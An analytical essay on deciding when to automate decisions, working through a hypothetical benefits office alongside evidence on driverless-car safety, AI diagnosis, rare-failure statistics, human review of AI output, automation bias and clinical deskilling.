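The benefits office can apply all four tests to two of its tasks. As before, its program reads forms slightly better than its caseworkers on average but does badly with handwriting. For refusals, suppose the program makes slightly fewer mistakes than the caseworkers.

| Test | Reading forms | Refusing claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fitts list | Program, on an updated list | Caseworker, as long as people have better judgment |
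| Stages and levels | Program, if it flags forms it can't read | Caseworker, with at most a suggestion from the program |
| Santander protocol | Program | Any of three outcomes, depending on two answers |
| Delegability factors | Program probably leads, with a person helping | Caseworker probably leads, with the program helping |

The Fitts list gives different results depending on how the assessor describes the task. Reading forms is routine work, which the 1951 report gave to machines, but it also involves perceiving patterns, which the report gave to people. An updated list removes this conflict. Refusing a claim is deduction if the claimant's savings are over the limit, and judgment if she missed the deadline because her mother was dying. An assessor who thinks machines now have better judgment would give both kinds of refusal to machines.

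An assessor who follows Parasuraman and colleagues would place reading forms in the information stages, and anyone can check the result against the original form. The decision to automate depends on whether the program flags handwriting it can't read, since caseworkers would otherwise have to check every form. The assessor would also ask whether caseworkers who no longer read forms get worse at judging hard claims.

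Refusing a claim means choosing an action, and a household can lose its home over a wrong refusal, so the same assessor would probably stop at level 4, where the program suggests a decision. But the procedure does not rule out level 5, where the program sends the refusal once a caseworker approves it.

The Santander protocol needs more assumptions. Suppose that the office is in Spain and that automation would halve the cost of either task. For refusals, suppose also that the need for expert judgment is 4 out of 5, that errors do critical harm, that claimants expect a person, and that the law requires human oversight. With plausible answers in the other fields, the scores are:

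| | Reading forms | Refusing by letter | Refusing by letter, counted as a credit decision | Refusing face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Resilience | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Regulation | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Trust | 0.10 | 0.55 | not reached | 0.75 |
| Weighted average | 0.18 | 0.46 | not reached | not reached |
| Outcome | Automate | Automate | Hybrid | Augment |

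Taken literally, the protocol would have the office automate refusals even though the law requires human oversight, because that requirement adds only 0.18 to the regulation score. A decision about credit would add another 0.22, but a benefit isn't credit. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warn that they set their numbers for banks and that public bodies need their own, so a sensible assessor would treat benefits like credit. The program would then refuse claims under supervision, which still gives it more power than level 4, where it would only make a suggestion.

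More strangely, the order of the gates means that adding a second serious risk can move a decision from a person to a program. If caseworkers deliver refusals in person and the office doesn't count benefits as credit, the role fails only at the trust gate, and a caseworker decides. If the office does count benefits as credit, the role fails at the regulation gate before anyone considers trust, and the program decides.

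The form also has no field for the program's accuracy. Errors affect the verdict only if someone estimates their cost at the net-benefit gate, for example by multiplying the chance of each error by its cost. Otherwise, the office would get the same verdict on reading forms even if the program misread 500 in 1,000. Anyone who first tested the program's competence, as Moor advised, would immediately reject a program that inaccurate.

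Lubars and Tan didn't include either task in their survey. The nearest examples are hiring, which averaged 2.2 when an expert would do it, and judging whether a defendant will reoffend, which averaged 1.8. Both suggest that people would want a caseworker to lead on refusals. Reading forms takes little creativity or social skill, so people would probably let the program do more of it. Here the result depends mostly on how much the raters trust the program, and therefore on who they are. The office's managers may trust it more than its claimants do, and the framework gives no reason to prefer one group's ratings to the other's.

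None of the four tests properly accounts for the view that a claimant is owed a decision by another person, however good the program is. The closest is a field in the Santander form that records whether customers expect a human. Answering "yes" adds 0.10 to the trust score, and an assessor would have to change the answer if claimants stopped expecting a human.

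## Does better performance settle the question?

A claimant who thinks the office owes her a decision by another person has no reason to change her mind when the program improves. Most other people, who tend to see better performance as reason enough to use a machine, also need to know how much harm its errors do. "Better" usually means fewer errors, and a program can make fewer errors than a caseworker and still do more harm if its errors are more serious.

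### Fewer errors, more harm

Expected loss combines the two. It is the chance of an error multiplied by what the error costs. For one kind of error, the expected loss per case is

*p* × [*d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × *h*]

Here *p* is the error rate, *d* is the share of errors that someone catches, *f* is the cost of a caught error and *h* is the harm from an uncaught one.

If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim and someone catches the mistake in time, the office spends an hour correcting it and the claimant gets her money a few days late. If nobody catches it, her household may not have the money for rent. We can score the harm as 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. These scores are value judgments of the kind Moor wanted people to make.

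| | Caseworker | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 50% |
| Average cost of an error | 109 | 505 |
| Expected loss per case | 3.27 | 5.05 |

The program makes a third as many errors as the caseworkers, but each one does 4.6 times as much harm on average, so the program does more harm in total. It is plausible that a smaller share of its errors are caught. A caseworker who has refused a claim by mistake may realise it when the claimant phones, or a colleague may notice something odd in the file. When the program refuses a claim, nobody in the office remembers the case.

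The program would become the better choice if the office caught more than about 68% of its errors. If the office kept catching 50%, the program's error rate would have to fall below about 0.65%.

The answer also depends on the task. If the error rates and the shares of errors caught stay the same, the program does less harm whenever a missed error is less than 11 times as harmful as a caught one. That is probably true of recording a change of address, so the office could sensibly use the program for that task but not for refusals.

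A machine that makes a third as many errors as a person does less harm overall, unless its errors are on average at least three times as harmful. Many published comparisons of people and machines measure only how often each is wrong, which alone doesn't show which does more harm.

### Driverless cars

Crash statistics are better evidence than error rates because they measure harm directly. If a car pulls out too early and another driver brakes in time, no crash is recorded. Researchers therefore don't have to estimate separately how many mistakes the car makes and how many of them other people keep from causing a crash.

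The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Companies that run driverless cars had to report even trivial contact, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported, so the researchers had to account for the difference. They started with 1,692 company reports from 2021 to 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents. They discarded incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. They then read descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For 22%, the answer was yes or maybe.

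Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
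| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

The last difference could still be due to chance. Results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but that rate was based on two crashes.

Waymo's own figures are even better. The latest peer-reviewed study it lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Over the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a driver by June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about 3 instead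 of about 58).

These studies are not fully independent, since they all use Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports, but they handle the data differently. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Teoh and colleagues did neither and still found 81% fewer injury crashes, so these adjustments probably don't explain much of the gap.

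The comparisons leave out several things:

- **Motorways.** The data cover only ordinary streets.
- **Empty cars.** Nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which one did were also 82% rarer.
- **Careful drivers.** The human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but a sober and attentive driver can't conclude that a Waymo drives better than she does.
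- **Other companies.** Cruise, a rival that General Motors has since closed, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, but nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate because it didn't publish its mileage.
- **Harm without a crash.** Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists cars that blocked emergency vehicles, passed school buses or parked in cycle lanes. A patient in a delayed ambulance could die without any crash appearing in the data.

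Streetsblog also objects that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. This adds to congestion but is unlikely to cancel the safety benefit. If the cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced to cause as many.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and agree on one. Microsoft AI announced the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the researchers tested the system. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations, in which a doctor or an AI system had to decide which questions to ask, which tests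 to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

The diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the cases. Doctors who could use textbooks and search the internet were right in 36%, and doctors without them in 22%. 박 (2026) reports these figures in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* ("Better than a doctor"), and also reports that the system scored 80% and doctors 47% on a set of emergency department cases.

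On the hardest cases, the system was wrong 17% of the time and doctors with references 64%. Each of its errors would have to do nearly four times as much harm as a doctor's before it did more harm overall. The study doesn't show whether they do, because the simulation did not establish what would have happened to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. The test also counts all wrong answers equally, though some may do more harm than others. A doctor who is baffled often knows it and sends the patient to a specialist. If a system gives a wrong diagnosis with no sign of doubt, the patient may go straight to the wrong treatment.

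박 cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the participating doctors were general practitioners and internists, whereas in a hospital specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard. The 64% is therefore not the error rate of the care such patients normally get. Journals also publish difficult cases because there was something unusual to find, so success on them is weak evidence about how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

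A separate study published in *Science* in 2026 used records of real emergency patients. According to a specialist quoted by the Science Media Centre, o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, identified the correct diagnosis at triage in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. The study covered only 76 patients, all at one leading hospital, so the gap between the model and the better doctor is about nine patients. Microsoft has arranged to study MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If that study follows the patients after their diagnosis, it could show how much harm the errors cause as well as how common they are.

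### Why rare disasters are hard to rule out

A few thousand cases are enough to estimate how often a common error occurs, but they provide very little information about a failure that happens once in a million cases, which may still account for most of the expected loss.

Let *r* be the chance of a disaster in each trial. The chance of no disaster in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that *r* is below about 3/*n*.

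Suppose the program at the benefits office handles 1,000 claims in its first week and none ends in disaster, such as a sick claimant losing both her home and her treatment. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 156 disasters a year. If each one counts as a loss of 10,000 on the earlier scale, the expected loss from disasters could be as high as 30 per case, about nine times the caseworker's entire expected loss. To show that disasters add less than 0.1 to the expected loss per case, the office would need 300,000 claims without one, which would take nearly six years.

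Kalra and Susan Paddock, a colleague at RAND, made this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

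The required distance also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. On the ordinary city streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. The Waymo cars in the study had none in 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about one over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo says that even the 271.3 million miles it has driven are too few to test for a difference in deaths.

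All these calculations assume that the machine stays the same. Waymo combines miles driven by successive versions of its software, which is normal practice in vehicle safety research and gives a fair picture of the service so far. But the next version will have driven none of those miles. The company tests each version before release, though those tests can miss a fault nobody thought to look for.

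Researchers can use simulation to gather more evidence without waiting for deaths. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the crashes that people have, but much weaker evidence about failures peculiar to machines. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have realised that someone might be under the car, so a set of reconstructed human crashes would probably not have included a similar case.

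### Deploying before the proof is in

Kalra and Groves's case for introducing driverless cars early is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's result from a year before, even though that result looks like a reason to keep the cars off the road. A small test fleet would take decades to drive the miles needed to prove the cars safe, so much of the proof can come only from using the cars.

Kalra and Groves's argument assumes that the cars are already 10% safer than the average driver when they go on sale, which is hard to verify. By a rough calculation, it would take about 25 billion miles of driving to distinguish cars that cause 10% fewer deaths from cars that cause just as many, about 90 times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. A regulator who accepts the argument therefore cannot check its main premise before acting on it. She has to look at injuries, which are far more common, and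 assume that deaths will fall along with them.

This is a reasonable bet with Waymo. Serious injuries have fallen even more than minor ones, and the difference is so large that deaths would have to follow a very different pattern to cancel it out. It would be a poor bet with a new company whose cars appeared to be 10% safer after a few million miles.

The regulator should also ask what happens if she is wrong. She can license a few hundred cars, count the injuries and withdraw permission if there are too many. Some people may be hurt who would otherwise have been safe, but the damage is limited and she learns from it. This is a large part of why early deployment makes sense for cars. The argument is much weaker for a program controlling the floodgates of a dam above a town, because its first failure might flood the town before anyone could learn from smaller ones.

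### Where averages mislead

The formula understates irreversible harm if an office counts errors as caught even when they were found too late to undo the harm. Suppose 80% of the program's wrong refusals eventually come to light. The expected loss is then 2.08 per case, well below the caseworker's 3.27. But if a quarter of those come to light only after the family has lost its home, repaying the money does not repair the damage. Only 60% of the errors were caught in time, and the expected loss is 4.06. An office that counted successful appeals without checking their dates would choose the program for the wrong reason.

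The decision to automate can be hard to reverse. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues consider the loss of staff knowledge effectively irreversible. An office that dismisses its caseworkers and then finds that the program is worse can't simply return to its old error rate.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are spread out or come all at once. Suppose claimants report every wrong refusal and staff can correct 20 a week before the rent is due. If a program wrongly refuses 10 claims every week, staff correct all of them, and the loss is 0.1 per claim. A second program makes no errors for 51 weeks and then, after a faulty update, wrongly refuses 520 claims in one week. Its error rate over the year is the same 1%, but staff correct only 20 of the refusals in time. The other 500 raise the loss to 9.6 per claim, nearly 100 times as high.

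In a correlated failure, many errors have one cause. One example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people on benefits. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues argue that AI systems tend to fail together when they meet something new or hostile, and that human staff are a safeguard because they don't fail at the same moment. In their protocol, they assume that this risk shrinks a little each year as AI becomes more reliable. This is only partly convincing, because greater reliability makes shared failures less frequent but doesn't reduce the number of people affected when one occurs. By then, there may also be fewer staff left who can take over.

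A clean record is also weaker evidence when the trials are correlated. The 3/*n* rule treats each trial as independent, but a thousand claims handled by one version of a program under one set of benefit rules are closer to a single test of whether that version has a serious fault.

People make correlated errors too. If a training manual misstates the rules, every caseworker who learned from it will refuse the same claims. A shared fault is also easier to fix in software than in people. One update can prevent every car in a fleet from passing stopped school buses, but no city has managed to get all its drivers to stop for them.

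Automation can also shift errors onto different people while lowering the average. The office's form-reading program misread 20 forms a week, compared with the caseworkers' 30, but all 20 came from the 40 claimants who write by hand. If 3 of the caseworkers' 30 mistakes fell on that group, the program raises the group's risk of a misread form from 7.5% to 50%, while everyone else's falls to zero. Those claimants could fairly ask why they should bear a greater risk so that others bear a smaller one, and pointing to the lower total would not answer them.

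In this case the office can avoid the problem by leaving handwritten forms with caseworkers and giving the program the rest. Together they would make 3 errors a week, fewer than either the caseworkers or the program would make alone. But the manager will only think of this if someone has broken the errors down by group.

Breaking figures down requires a lot of data. In the IIHS study, three of Waymo's crashes involved cyclists. Its cyclist crash rate was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but with so few crashes the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to more than three times as high. The study therefore couldn't show whether the cars were making cyclists less safe while protecting everyone else. With over five times the mileage, Waymo now reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

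### What evidence would be enough

The most useful step for driverless cars would be to make every company report its mileage, broken down by place and by whether anyone was supervising. Teoh and colleagues ask for this, and for crash reports that researchers can use without reading hundreds of descriptions by hand. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. With better records, a regulator could notice within months if a new version or a new company was doing worse.

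The benefits office could settle the question of ordinary errors with a trial that assigns claims at random to the program or to caseworkers. Shortly before each refused claimant's rent was due, other staff would re-examine the file, record whether anyone had already caught a mistake, and correct it if not. At 500 claims a week, the program would make about 100 errors in 20 weeks. If claimants or staff had already caught 80 of them, the true share caught in time would probably lie between 71% and 87%, above the 68% at which the program breaks even. The office should set the 68% threshold before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result, and should check separately for groups who do worse.

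No trial of that length could rule out a rare disaster, but the office can limit the damage one would do, which is often easier than proving that one won't happen. It could stop the program automatically whenever refusals rise well above normal, so that a faulty update could not refuse 520 people before anyone noticed. It could also keep paying existing claimants until the time for an appeal has run out. If that cut the harm of a missed error from 1,000 to 100, the expected loss would be 0.57 per case with a caseworker and 0.55 with the program, even if half the program's errors still went uncaught.

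## Does keeping a person in the process make it safer?

The benefits office could also have a caseworker check the program's decisions before they go out. Many organisations settle on this kind of compromise. A reviewer can correct the program's mistakes, but can also introduce new ones by overruling decisions that were right.

Suppose the program refuses 10,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are wrong. The reviewer catches 40 of the 100, but she also wrongly overrides 2% of the 9,900 correct refusals, which adds 198 errors. The office ends up with 258 errors instead of 100, and its error rate rises from 1% to about 2.6%.

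Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Review therefore reduces errors only if *w* is below *c* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*). Here the limit is about 0.4%, or one wrongful override in every 250 correct refusals. The limit falls as the program improves. If the program got 5% of refusals wrong, the same reviewer would correct slightly more errors than she introduced. If it got 0.1% wrong, her review would reduce errors only if she wrongly overrode no more than four in every 10,000 correct refusals.

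A simple count treats all errors as equally harmful, though. This reviewer prevents 40 wrong refusals but causes 198 wrong payments, so an office would do better with her only if it considers a wrong refusal at least about five times as harmful as a wrong payment.

### Are people and AI better together?

The rates in this example are invented, but researchers have measured how well people and AI do together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. On average, someone who knew which was better would have gotten better results by using it alone.

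It mattered a great deal which was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One team, Cabrera and colleagues, found both patterns using the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
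|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. That would weaken the case for the usual compromise, in which a person reviews the program's work. Offices tend to automate a task because the program does it better than their staff, and a reviewer is most likely to lower accuracy on those tasks.

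Human factors researchers had seen much the same with simpler machines. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes earlier findings that people with a very reliable aid did better than people without one, but not as well as if they had always followed it. But it also cites research, by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon among others, indicating that people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

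Newer evidence is similar. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviews experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. In every experiment, people with AI advice were no more accurate than the AI alone.

Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used AI much weaker than today's, and few researchers have repeated them with current models. If the pattern holds, better AI will make reviewers less useful, because people will judge better than the AI on fewer tasks. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) conclude in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that if people do best by always following the AI, it is unclear why they should be involved at all, unless there are ethical or legal reasons.

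But these averages mostly reflect one way of combining people and AI, so they don't rule out others. In over 95% of the cases that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision. Only three of the experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

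### Too much trust and too little

Reviewers can rely on a machine too much, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, or neglect one that would help, which they called disuse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is a kind of misuse.

A reviewer's ordinary week encourages automation bias. If she reads 50 refusals a day and 1% are wrong, she sees an error every other day. If she catches 40% of these errors, she finds about one a week. She is right to agree with the program on the other 99% of refusals. Bainbridge's warning that people cannot keep watch for long when little happens applies to her as much as to a plant operator.

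Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers allow too many of them because they forget how rare the real problem is. Suppose the office adds a warning light that comes on for 90% of the program's errors and for only 10% of its correct refusals. If 100 of 10,000 refusals are errors, the light comes on for 90 errors and 990 correct refusals. Only one warning in 12 is real, so the reviewer may soon stop checking them.

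People also hold back from using AI because of how it makes them look. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images. The workers gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. The workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

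When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, that rate fell to 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers feared that following the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. The fear had some basis, because when Almog later had workers rate each other, they penalised three additional switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

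A manager can check whether reviewers are just approving everything by counting how often they override the program. But reviewers who know about the count may override correct answers to show that they are thinking for themselves.

### When the person has to take over

In other arrangements the person stands by in case the machine fails, rather than checking each answer. This is partial automation, which led Young and Stanton to their cliff-edge principle.

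Human factors researchers pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation generally went with better performance while the machine worked and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The pattern was strongest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do, though only a few of the experiments compared the two. Most of the participants were students in simulations, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real control room.

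The crash of Air France flight 447 is the best-known real case. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed it from the flight recorders in its 2012 final report. On 1 June 2009, the plane, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice then disrupted the airspeed sensors, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected.

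The co-pilot who took the controls pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds later, his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds". The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time it recovered the aircraft had climbed steeply and lost about 50 knots. The stall warning, which signals that the wings are about to lose lift, then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the co-pilot kept pulling the nose up.

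The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Around then, the aircraft was flying so abnormally that its speed readings became invalid and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot finally, and correctly, pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The recordings end 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

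All three pilots had thousands of hours of flying experience: 2,936 for the co-pilot at the controls, 6,547 for the other co-pilot and 10,988 for the captain. Each had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings in the most recent training season. But neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

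The fault that disconnected the autopilot also deprived the crew of the information they needed to fly the plane themselves. This is likely to happen in other systems too, since a machine often hands over control because its readings no longer make sense. Hours spent supervising an autopilot in calm air are therefore weak evidence that a pilot can take over in an emergency. A single crash can't show that autopilots make flying more dangerous overall, but an airline that relies on its pilots as a safeguard against autopilot failure has to train them for it.

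### Do doctors lose skill?

People can lose the ability to do a task when a machine usually does it. This loss, called deskilling, is harder to observe than a crash. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The standard measure of doctors' performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

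*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

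Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this may undermine earlier trials that seemed to show AI helping. If doctors who get used to AI become worse without it, a trial that compares their results with and without AI will make the AI look better than it is.

There are good reasons to treat this result with caution. The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so something else that changed at the same time may have affected the result. For example, Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The rate also fell most at the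 centres where it had been highest, which could have happened by chance. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

The nearest thing to a replication did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

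| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. But the results don't rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points for the experienced doctors.

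Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have got used to paying less attention rather than forgotten anything. In an earlier experiment that both teams cite, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on, which fits this explanation.

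Other evidence is mildly reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better on their own, but it studied only six doctors. Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years, which a commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls "a reassuring signal". But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

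The harm from a loss of skill depends on how often doctors work without AI. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026) covered 17,604 examinations and found a detection rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. Suppose AI raises the rate by 2.2 points when it is on, as in those data, but the resulting loss of skill lowers it by 6 points when AI is off, as in Poland. A hospital's overall detection rate would then rise only if it used AI in about three-quarters or more of its examinations, so the occasional day without AI would be less of a concern than using it only half the time.

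### Oversight that exists on paper

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

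Green criticizes these policies for assuming that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, when most research suggests they can't do so reliably. As a result, Green argues, the policies also make bad algorithms look acceptable. An agency that could not defend a program on its merits can adopt it by adding a reviewer, who may then take the blame when the program fails.

The pooled experiments support the first criticism when the program is better than the reviewer. But they also show that people usually do better with AI than without it. If the office previously had only caseworkers, a program with a reviewer may well be an improvement, even if the program alone would be better still. Green's second criticism still holds. If a reviewer catches only 40% of errors, a program that is too inaccurate to use alone may still be too inaccurate with her reviewing it.

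Green proposes that government agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, not that they let algorithms decide alone. An agency would explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, much as Endsley's rule puts it on whoever wants to automate.

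His criticism applies to people who judge individual cases as the algorithm decides them, not to a manager who watches totals. If refusals jumped after a faulty update, she could see that something was wrong without being a better judge of claims than the program. A person with the power to stop the system can be a good safeguard against correlated failures but a poor one against scattered errors.

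### Making the reviewer's job possible

Defenders of oversight can reply that reviewers fail because organisations design their job badly. The usual remedy is a better interface, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and think a lack of feedback explains the result. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments in which people learned after each case whether the answer had been right. People who saw the AI's explanations without this feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the true figure could be zero. An explanation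 may sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and people need feedback to learn to tell the difference. None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so something else could explain the gap.

Feedback is also hard to provide outside a laboratory. A reviewer at the benefits office may not learn for months that she wrongly approved a refusal, and she may never learn of it if the claimant doesn't appeal.

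A simpler remedy is to have people review fewer cases. Suppose the program flags the 500 refusals it is least sure of, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. The same reviewer, at the same rates as before, catches 24 of the 60 errors and wrongly overrides 9 of the 440 correct refusals. The office ends up with 85 errors, compared with 100 with no review and 258 if she reviewed every case. She would probably do better, because she would have 20 times as long for each case. The 40 errors in the unflagged refusals would still get through, so the office should also have her check a random sample of the unflagged refusals.

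Reviewers could also decide before they see the program's answer. People and AI tend to make different mistakes, so combining their answers is most useful when neither has influenced the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which combining human and AI diagnoses gave better results than either alone.

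Suppose a caseworker at the office gets 3% of decisions wrong, the program gets 1% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. In 10,000 claims they would disagree about 394, and the program would be right in 297 of those. If a second caseworker settled the disagreements correctly 90% of the time, about 42 errors would remain, including 3 that the first caseworker and the program had both made. The program alone would make 100. But the first caseworker must still decide every claim, so the office saves no labour, and the benefit shrinks if the caseworker and the program tend to get the same confusing claims wrong.

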